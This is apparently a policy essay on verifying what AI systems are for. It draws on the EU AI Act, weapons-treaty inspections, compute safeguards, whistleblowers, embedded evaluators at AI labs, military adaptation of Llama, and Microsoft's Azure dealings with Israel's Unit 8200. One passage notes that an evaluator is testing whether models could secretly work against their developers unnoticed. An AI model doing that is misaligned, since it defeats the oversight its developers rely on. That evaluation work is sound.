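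The 2026 amendment goes further in this direction with two new prohibitions, on AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says both apply from 2 December 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has published a copy of the full text as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider violates either prohibition if generating the banned material is the system's intended purpose. A provider also violates it if the system's design, training or capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

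This second route does not require anyone to show what the provider wanted. Much of it concerns facts that a proof could help establish, such as what data the provider used and how often the model produced forbidden images in a test. But the amendment prohibits people and organisations from using a system only if they do so "for the purpose of" generating the material, and no fact about training can establish that purpose.

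### Exclusions for military and research purposes

Whether the Act applies at all also depends on a system's purpose. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that public or private organisations supply or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". One reason is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, adds that international law is the more suitable framework for military AI.

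The Act excludes systems that somebody places on the market, puts into service or uses for these purposes, "with or without modification". This is broader than the description in the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a page of questions and answers, which says the excluded systems are "exclusively designed" for these purposes. A commercial system that nobody designed for an army can therefore fall outside the Act while an army is using it. The Act could also apply to one of the two laboratories' models and not the other, even though their weights are identical. The interior ministry would probably argue that finding dissenters is a matter of national security, and if the argument succeeded, the Act would not apply to its system.

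The Act excludes research in two provisions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Both exclusions are reasonable, since most experiments harm nobody and researchers could not work if each one needed the paperwork of a commercial product. If Urbina and Ekins had run their test in the EU under the current Act, it would probably have counted as research. The early work of somebody with worse motives might also count, at least until a regulator had reason to doubt that it was research.

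The exclusions therefore leave verifiers with the least evidence for the claims about purpose that most need checking. Intended purpose is determined from documents, many of which the Act requires from the providers it covers. If a developer successfully claims a military or research purpose, the Act no longer requires those documents.

### A compute threshold for general-purpose models

General-purpose models do not fit a scheme based on intended purpose, because their providers intend them for almost everything. The Act defines such a model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform many different tasks competently. Article 51 classifies the most powerful of these models by capability. A model presents "systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties, if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes that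 a model has these capabilities above the threshold mentioned earlier, 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* shows that the current text has the same figure and requires the Commission to update the threshold when better algorithms or chips make it outdated.

A provider can contest the presumption. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a summary of official guidance on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the provider must show from the model's capabilities that the model does not present a systemic risk, so good intentions are not a defence. This part of the Act suits privacy-preserving verification well because a developer can prove both its compute and its test results.

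But the threshold misses small models with dangerous uses. Even if the Mac that ran MegaSyn had performed 10 trillion operations per second, which is generous for a computer of its age, six hours of work would have come to about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. The threshold is tens of millions of times higher. By a common rule of thumb, the largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained needed about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, which is still less than a thousandth of the threshold.

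Specialised models may not count as general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the criteria in its guidelines are more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A model that produces only molecules or proteins does not seem to meet them. The compute rule is therefore weakest for the specialised models whose purpose is easiest to infer from their data and objectives.

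### How much a trace is worth

A calculation shows how much a verifier can learn from finding a trace or not finding one. Suppose 10,000 developers build molecule generators and 100 of them want poisons. Thirty of those 100 reward toxicity in a run the verifier can see. The other 70 use a different machine or hide their work in some other way. Of the 9,900 developers with acceptable purposes, 99 also reward toxicity, perhaps for cancer research or to test their safeguards. The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values.

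The verifier finds the trace in 129 cases, and 30 of those developers want poisons. Finding the trace therefore raises the probability that a developer has a harmful purpose from 1% to about 23%. That is a good reason to read contracts and emails and to interview staff, though it is not enough to convict anybody. Among the 9,871 developers without the trace, 70 want poisons, so not finding it lowers the probability only slightly, from 1% to 0.7%.

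In general, let a be the probability that a developer with a harmful purpose leaves a visible trace, and b the probability that one with an acceptable purpose does. Finding the trace multiplies the odds of a harmful purpose by a/b, and not finding it multiplies them by (1 − a)/(1 − b). A trace can be strong evidence of a harmful purpose even when most harmful projects don't leave one, as long as acceptable projects rarely do. Its absence is strong evidence against a harmful purpose only when a is close to 1, meaning that almost nobody can pursue that purpose without leaving the trace where the verifier is looking.

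If 99 of the 100 developers who want poisons left the trace, a clean record would reduce the probability of a harmful purpose to about 1 in 10,000. A regulator might come close to that rate for projects that need a rare, tightly controlled dataset or more computing power than anyone can hide, but the MegaSyn test needed only public data, an old computer and one night.

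## Weapons treaties that ban a purpose

Germs, poisons and nuclear fuel all have peaceful uses, so governments that wanted to ban weapons made from them had to decide how to handle purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a purpose but provides no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also bans a purpose, but it adds lists of chemicals and an organisation that inspects factories. Nuclear inspectors mostly count material rather than judge its purpose.

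### Germs without inspectors

Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or keeping biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. A vaccine company may grow anthrax bacteria, and an army may keep a small stock to test its detectors, but anthrax bacteria of a type or in a quantity that makes sense only for a weapon are illegal. Because the treaty uses this criterion instead of a list of banned agents, it also covers organisms that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972. The drawback is that compliance can depend on why a state holds an agent.

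A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union, one of those five, signed the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation presented as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the military's role until 1992.

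In 1995 member states of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add verification. The chairman's draft of 2001 required states to declare their most relevant facilities, such as biodefence laboratories, and provided for routine visits and for investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it that July. American officials argued that visits would not catch a determined cheat, because a weapons programme could hide in a plant with a legitimate civilian use, and that they would expose biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) also lists export controls among the disputes that caused the talks to fail, and notes that the Convention still has no standing verification system. Daley gives a fermenter as an example of the technical difficulty, since it may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.

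Around 2000, as part of its biodefence work, the US Defense Department built a small germ factory in Nevada from parts that anyone could buy, to find out whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. It used the factory to grow a harmless relative of anthrax. A visiting inspector would have found a plant capable of making a biological weapon, and would have had to decide whether to believe the department's explanation of what it was for.

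### Chemicals with lists and inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons partly by their intended purpose. Toxic chemicals and their ingredients count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack.

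Three lists of chemicals, called schedules, make this treaty easier to check. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks and dyes but which can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that the plastics industry now uses in huge quantities. Governments declare the plants that handle more than set amounts of these chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons then visit and compare the plant with its declaration.

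The schedules are proxy rules, so an inspector at a phosgene plant can check records, equipment and samples without learning what the plant's manager intends. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that chemical weapons have a narrow military role, while the chemical industry reaches into much of the economy. To protect their trade secrets, companies therefore pressed for limits on the inspections.

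Chlorine is not on any of the lists, because cities need it to disinfect water. During Syria's civil war, government helicopters dropped it on towns, and a joint investigation by the UN and the inspectors' organisation held the government responsible for attacks in 2014 and 2015. The general purpose criterion made that chlorine a chemical weapon. But the investigators could establish its purpose only after the attacks, from witnesses and the remains of the containers, and a visit to a chlorine factory would not have revealed it.

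### Counting nuclear material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most of its members to build nuclear weapons. As Vaynman and Volpe explain, these members can still produce fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that fuels a bomb's core, if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that its use is peaceful. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which it cannot rule out that somebody could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235, or low-enriched uranium containing 75 kilograms of that isotope. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month.

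Much of the work is bookkeeping. For each period, inspectors calculate

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

The answer is rarely exactly zero, because no one can measure tonnes of material perfectly. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements could be off by 1%, the books alone cannot rule out a loss of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The agency therefore also uses cameras and seals.

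The standard safeguards agreement commits the IAEA to detecting diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to determine what missing material is for, which they could not do. If 8 kilograms of plutonium are missing, the state has to explain the loss, whatever it wanted the plutonium for. If all the declared material is present, inspectors can conclude that the state has not diverted it, but not that the state doesn't want a bomb. Vaynman and Volpe quote a 1963 US intelligence estimate that the plutonium route, in its early stages, is "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". A government can keep perfect records for years while it builds up material and skills, and then leave the treaty on three months' notice.

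Safeguards are still very useful, because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without fissile material. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares a ban on producing the material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants that are hard to disguise. Weapons work is quick, small in scale, and can pass for tests of ordinary explosives, so inspectors would need access to many military bases.

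In AI, a leading developer's training run is the large and slow activity, while adapting or prompting the finished model is small and quick. But the comparison fails in one important way, because someone can copy a model's weights and leave the original where the inspector last saw it. A kilogram of plutonium can only be in one place, so taking it leaves a shortfall in the inventory.

### Inspections that reveal too much

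The American complaint about the germ protocol, that visits would reveal too little about weapons and too much about everything else, recurs throughout the history of arms control. Coe and Vaynman turned it into a mathematical model. State B may secretly arm, and state A may monitor it. In each period, an attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ (lambda), and success is immediately visible to everyone. Let m be the probability that monitoring detects an attempt before it succeeds. Cheating then comes to light with probability λ + m(1 − λ), and B will keep the agreement if

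**(λ + m(1 − λ)) × S ≥ G**

Here S is the most that A can offer B for complying, which B loses if exposed, and G is B's expected gain from cheating, net of costs. Both account for states valuing the future less than the present. The formula sets a minimum for m. But closer monitoring also shows A where B is weak. Beyond some level of access, A would gain more from exploiting what it has learned, through an attack or its own arms build-up, than from honouring the agreement, and this sets a maximum for m. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

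Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq between the Gulf War and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, so it could apparently have avoided the war by giving inspectors full access. But the United States was also trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam lived in the palaces that inspectors wanted to search, and the office that concealed his weapons programmes also handled his personal security. He obstructed the inspectors, and senior American officials mistakenly took this as a sign that he had weapons to hide. Captured recordings of his meetings later showed that he and his officials worried the inspections would endanger the regime.

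Better technology can ease this trade-off. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles needed a check at a factory that also made permitted missiles. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. This was an early example of what is now called structured transparency. A zero-knowledge proof of training could do something similar for a limit on computing power, so that a state could safely accept more monitoring.

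Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare all training runs above a certain size. He argues that even a series of summary reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's computing is, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images and hiring records. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. States that fear this share less, which leaves more doubt about compliance and prompts demands for more access. A well-designed cryptographic protocol can limit what the proof itself reveals, but a government must still judge how much remaining doubt it should accept.

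Coe and Vaynman's theory therefore fits limits on the size of training runs quite well. It does not fit a ban on a purpose, because they assume that inspectors free to go anywhere at any time would be certain to detect cheating. That is reasonable for missiles and battleships, but not for a computation that would be the same whatever the developer's purpose. They also assume that monitoring never produces a false alarm, but a ban on rewarding toxicity would have caught the scientists who ran MegaSyn as a warning.

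The assumption that success is visible is doubtful for AI as well. A new missile force is hard to hide, but a state could train a forbidden model and use it quietly. Only monitoring would then expose the cheating, with probability m. If λ is 0.2 and m is 0.5, the chance of exposure falls from 60% to 50%, and A would have to monitor more closely to bring it back to 60%.

### Weapons that look like civilian products

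Vaynman and Volpe explain why inspections are harder for some technologies than for others. They coded 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and by how widely armies and the economy use the technology. Wide use matters because inspectors will see many unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe expected each combination of these two features to present a different obstacle, and the record largely matched their expectations.

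| | Narrow range of uses | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

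A technology's military and civilian uses can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of long-range missiles, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. By the early 1970s military missiles were kept in underground silos, while space rockets were still launched from large, well-known pads. The United States could now tell them apart by satellite, and it stopped demanding inspections.

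A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite (ASAT) weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet side repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that it would "not be used as an ASAT system in any respect". This may well have been true, but it was a statement about future use, and they struggled to find a way for the Soviet side to verify it.

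Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right box the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. Their evidence for this is at most suggestive. The box contains only five technologies, and states did reach an agreement on one of them, biotechnology, although Vaynman and Volpe regard it as badly flawed. Their data also exclude technologies that merely improve other weapons, as much of military AI does, because states often have little to gain from limiting them.

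For a specialised AI system, such as one trained to pick out tanks, a private proof about the training data might reveal signs of military use and little else. The argument that these signs will lie deep in the system's code, which states will refuse to expose, is therefore too pessimistic about such systems. It is also too optimistic about general-purpose models, which may contain no such signs because their military use begins with a prompt.

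Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, and accepting that others can respond only after the damage is done. *AI and Arms Control* takes a compatible view. It concludes that a total ban on military AI is probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available, but that states might be able to prohibit or regulate specific uses. The Syrian case suggests that evidence of a prohibited use can be clear, although it may arrive late.

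### Safeguards for computing power

Baker and colleagues began with a framework from the IAEA and adapted it to AI. Organisations would confidentially declare their large computing clusters and what they did with them, much as states declare nuclear material. Verifiers would then have four subgoals:

- confirm that the declared computing took place as declared;
- test whether the declared models, data and code have the required properties;
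- check that nobody is using a declared cluster for large undeclared work;
- check that there are no large undeclared clusters.

If all four claims are true, no large violation can exist. A cheater will choose the subgoal where detection is least likely, so the system is only as likely to catch a violation as its weakest check. If three of the checks would each catch a violation 95% of the time and the fourth only 30%, the whole system would catch a cheater about 30% of the time.

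Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four subgoals. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The hardware layers need much more research, and someone determined could probably get around them today, but the human layers could start sooner.

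The measurable rules that the plan covers include tests for dangerous abilities, filters on prompts, and a halt to further development of a risky model. A purpose must first be translated into a measurable rule, as when a limit on military models became a limit on weapons data. The chemical weapons treaty also relies on measurable rules for routine checks, but it backs them with the general purpose criterion. An AI agreement with only measurable rules would not cover a general model used by a targeting unit, just as the chemical weapons treaty would not cover chlorine, which is not on its schedules, without that criterion. The drafters could avoid this gap by banning the purpose in the agreement's text and using the technical rules for inspection.

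The other limitation is that these methods are meant for large-scale work, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of advanced chips running for several months. The methods should be able to verify a rule about 90% of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a developer could process the last fraction with little computing. Baker and colleagues see some benefit in this limit, since checks on small-scale computing could extend to consumers' own machines and invite government overreach. On-chip features and network taps might cover small deployments of leading models, if the weights never left monitored chips. But a supplier that adapts a freely available model to sort messages by loyalty might need only a handful of chips for a few days, which is too little computing for the system to be expected to detect.

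### People who know the purpose

Human sources can reveal a purpose because people can know why they are doing something. Baker and colleagues designed the three human layers to expose breaches of technical rules, but an employee who can report an undeclared dataset can also report who ordered the model. For example, the United States and the inspectors missed parts of Iraq's weapons programmes for years, until Saddam's son-in-law fell out with the family, defected and brought them to light.

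Whether such a person comes forward depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose each employee who knows of a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is over 99% if 500 people know, but only about 5% if five do. Hundreds of people may work on a training run, so an undeclared run is hard to keep secret, but far fewer may know what the run is for. In the laboratory that supplies the interior ministry, most engineers could believe they were building a coding assistant while a few executives negotiated the contract. Assuming independence also overstates the chance of a report, because people who share a secret often share a loyalty or a fear that keeps them quiet.

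Employees can also falsely accuse an innocent laboratory. If each of its 500 employees has a 0.1% chance of making a mistaken or malicious accusation, there is a 39% chance of at least one. A report about a dataset can be checked against the dataset, but the only evidence of what an executive said in a meeting is often one person's word against another's.

To encourage honest reports, Baker and colleagues suggest anonymity, financial rewards and regular in-person meetings between staff and verifiers. Employees could also privately read some of their employer's claims to check for false ones. Interviews might expose a lie that nobody volunteers to report, since people who have agreed on a lie may struggle to tell it consistently. More reliable lie detectors would make interviews more effective, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them. Intelligence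 agencies can gather evidence without the other side's cooperation, but a neutral third party often cannot check their findings.

These methods give up much of the privacy that the technical ones protect. A person who talks may reveal a trade secret, a customer's name or a colleague's private life along with the violation, and an intelligence agency that intercepts messages collects all of these in bulk. Baker and colleagues would confine interviews and whistleblowing to a narrow set of agreed questions. That seems workable for "did you train on this dataset?" but much less so for "what did your managers want the model for?", because almost any conversation could be relevant to the second question. The answer can also go out of date, since a company may find a new customer the week after the interview.

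### Evaluators inside the companies

The largest experiment of this kind began in September 2026, without a treaty. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that both companies then joined Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia in signing a voluntary White House pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

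Anthropic described giving evaluators access similar to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, they would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Someone with that access would almost certainly learn what the staff think their models are for.

The first arrangements were less independent than that suggests. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and pays Faculty for the work. Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group. Some evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

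Publication caused a longer dispute. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and one measure under discussion was to have company employees observe them as they worked. Companies and evaluators face the same trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found between states. Another person told Reuters that the secrets a company most wants to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge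 a model's risk.

Employees had reason to be careful too. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear would weaken any scheme that depends on staff talking freely, whoever is right about the dismissals.

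On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise because they do not provide employee-level access. Each evaluator gets what its assessment needs, which can include source code, training data and discussions with researchers. Apollo has a team of six for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. That is an important question about any intentions the models may have, but the assessment does not cover the company's intentions.

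Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, and can say so if OpenAI's redactions or refusals limit its conclusions. But it may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an evaluator under the same terms worked at the laboratory that supplies the interior ministry, and an engineer told her about the list of dissenters, she could publish that only if the laboratory formally confirmed it or she found independent proof, such as the contract.

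## Suppliers that cannot see the use: Llama and Microsoft Azure

If the evaluator did find the contract, she would know what the laboratory's model was for when the two sides signed it. If the ministry put the model to a second use next spring, she would have to check again. A training run is easier to check because it ends. Once the developer has published the last fingerprint in the chain, later events can't change what the run was. Downstream use has no fixed end, so a verifier who has checked a million prompts still can't know what the next one will be.

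The guess also becomes less reliable over time. Suppose an inspection finds that a customer has a clean record, and the customer then has a 1% chance each month of starting a forbidden use. The chance that the forbidden use has begun is 1% after one month, but about 30% after three years without another inspection.

### Every running copy

Use is also spread over copies of the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, sets two conditions for verifying a claim about inference, such as the claim that nobody is using a model to make weapons. The verifier must know about every running copy, and every known copy must have the agreed oversight. Missing even one copy matters because someone planning a forbidden use will look for an unwatched one. A verifier who watches 999 copies out of 1,000 may see nearly all the ordinary use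 and none of the forbidden use.

Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to meet the first condition is to keep the weights inside a few monitored data centres. The security would have to stop the developer's own staff, or the government that hosts the data centre, from copying them. They estimate this would take one to five years to develop. Another option is to encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can read them. A more speculative one is to run a small part of the model, perhaps a single layer, in a central data centre, so that no copy works without it.

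All of this assumes the developer has kept the weights secret. Scher and Thiergart think that if people can run the model on consumer hardware, controlling all of that hardware is probably infeasible.

### A military tool built on Llama

Meta released its Llama language models as open-weight models, meaning that anyone could download the weights. Users had to accept a licence that banned uses including "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had built a military tool on Llama anyway.

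Their main evidence was a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three institutions, two of which belong to the PLA's leading research body. The researchers had further trained an early Llama model with 13 billion weights on 100,000 records of military dialogue. The resulting model, ChatBIT, was meant to process intelligence and answer questions from people making operational decisions, and the researchers hoped to try it later on strategic planning and command decisions. They claimed that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4.

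This shows that military researchers adapted Llama, but not that the tool worked well or that any soldier used it. The paper did not explain how the researchers measured performance or mention whether ChatBIT was in service. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's abilities, and neither the researchers nor China's defence ministry replied to questions. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much and called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (word fragments) used in ordinary training.

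She may well have been right about the quality, but a job this small is also very easy to hide. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token. If each record had 500 tokens and the researchers went through the records three times, they needed about 10<sup>19</sup> operations, which one modern AI chip can do in less than a day.

Pomfret and Pang found two more papers like this. In one, researchers at a state aviation company described using Llama to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from the air. The other described "intelligence policing", in which Llama processed large amounts of data to help police make decisions, similar to what the interior ministry wanted from its laboratory. All three projects became known because the researchers published them. A unit that published nothing would have left nothing for a journalist to find, so the papers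 are a poor guide to how many such projects exist.

Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta also said it took measures to prevent misuse, but Pomfret and Pang noted that the company had few ways to enforce its terms on a public model.

### What a licence can enforce

Within days, Meta opened Llama to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024). Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand received similar access, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*. Gizmodo described the announcement as a shift away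 from Meta's acceptable use policy.

Some of Clegg's examples were mild, such as an Oracle tool that summarises aircraft maintenance documents. But he also wrote that Scale AI was adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". The ChatBIT researchers hoped to do much the same thing, so the main difference between the permitted project and the forbidden one was who was running it.

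That is a defensible position for an American company, and it is usually easier to check who a user is than what the user wants. But Meta can check neither when anyone can download the model. It cannot even see all the uses it approved, because some of them run in data centres operated by security agencies, where Clegg says IBM was bringing Llama.

The licence still has some effect. A large company with lawyers and assets will usually obey it, because Meta could sue. It works best for conditions that outsiders can check, such as the requirement that any service with more than 700 million users get separate permission from Meta, since no company can hide a service that large. A military research institute has much less to fear, because it doesn't need to advertise a product and Meta would have little hope of enforcing a judgment against it. Even if Meta won in court, it could not get the files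 back. RSIS (2025), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, also identifies enforcement as the weak point, because users can modify a released model for purposes its developer never intended.

Open-weight developers have since taken different approaches. Meta kept the military ban in its published policy for Llama 4, released in April 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model that January under the MIT licence, a short standard licence that does not restrict what people use the software for. OpenAI chose another standard licence, Apache 2.0, for its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Such licences do not restrict use partly because, under the usual definition of open source, a licence may not forbid use in a particular field. An army can therefore adapt R1 without breaching any licence term on military use. The difference between licences matters legally,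 but it makes little difference to a verifier, who cannot count the copies whether or not the licence bans military use.

### Palestinian phone calls on Azure

A supplier that keeps the machines seems much better able to control how they are used than one that gives away the weights. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) draws a similar contrast between exporting chips and renting out computing power. An exporter cannot recall a chip or control what the buyer does with it, whereas a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time. Microsoft's dealings with an Israeli intelligence unit show that this control is limited when the provider does not read what its customer stores.

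Azure is Microsoft's cloud business, and Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, roughly comparable to America's National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications, including +972 Magazine, reported that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the +972 version, draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The documents suggested that servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

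Before it used Azure, the unit used its own servers to store the calls of tens of thousands of people it regarded as suspects. Azure allowed it to keep the calls of millions of people, and several sources said the goal was "a million calls an hour".

The sources disagreed about what the archive was for, or at least emphasised different uses. Several said it had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used it to plan airstrikes in Gaza and that it often provided the basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest somebody but lacked a good enough reason, it found "the excuse" in the archive. The same recordings could help to stop an attack or supply a pretext for an arrest, depending on what an officer searched for.

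### What Microsoft could check

Microsoft had already looked into its work for the Israeli military once, after employees and journalists raised concerns. In May 2025 it said that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service (Microsoft, 2025).

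According to the same statement, the review could not cover how customers use Microsoft's software on their own servers and devices, or what the Israeli government does on other companies' clouds, because Microsoft cannot see either.

After the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a second review. The National's *Microsoft disables services to unit in Israel's Ministry of Defence* (2025) covered the first results, which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent to employees on 25 September. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company followed two principles, that it does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians and that it does not open its customers' content in this type of investigation.

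These principles are hard to apply together because whether a customer is breaking the first depends on content that the second protects. Smith presents both as matters of privacy, but the first protects people whose calls might be recorded, while the second protects the customer who holds the recordings.

The reviewers therefore relied on Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These contained evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting", such as the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of a ministry unit's subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Smith did not say what the storage contained. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties* says Microsoft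 reportedly found a violation of its ban on mass surveillance, a firmer conclusion than the one in Smith's letter.

The first review focused on harm to people in the war and the second on the storage of phone calls, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. But both reviews had much the same kind of evidence. The important difference was probably that the second reviewers had a precise allegation to test, which named a military unit, a location and a type of file. It is hard to learn much from a bill for storage in the Netherlands without being told what is stored there. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

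Some Microsoft employees may have known more than the company's records showed. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the unit had told executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary that it was running out of server space and that the files were audio. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out", the source said. Microsoft denied knowing about any surveillance of civilians and said its relationship with the unit was based on cybersecurity. It told the Guardian that it had "no information" about the kind of data the military planned to store, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response*.

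The Israeli military first replied that its agreements with civilian companies were legally supervised and that it followed international law in fighting terrorism. After the story appeared, it also denied that Microsoft had ever helped it store or process data, according to +972 Magazine. That denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's account, because the company had said in May that it sold cloud and AI services to the defence ministry, and in September it found evidence of the storage in the Netherlands.

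### After Microsoft cut the service

Unlike Meta, Microsoft could switch off the service, but the customer kept its recordings. The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief* cites the Guardian as reporting that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands after the investigation came out. Extracts from the Guardian's report published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre add that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the Guardian's questions about this.

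In 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting services to Israel, +972 Magazine reports. A government that expects such restrictions can arrange an alternative in advance.

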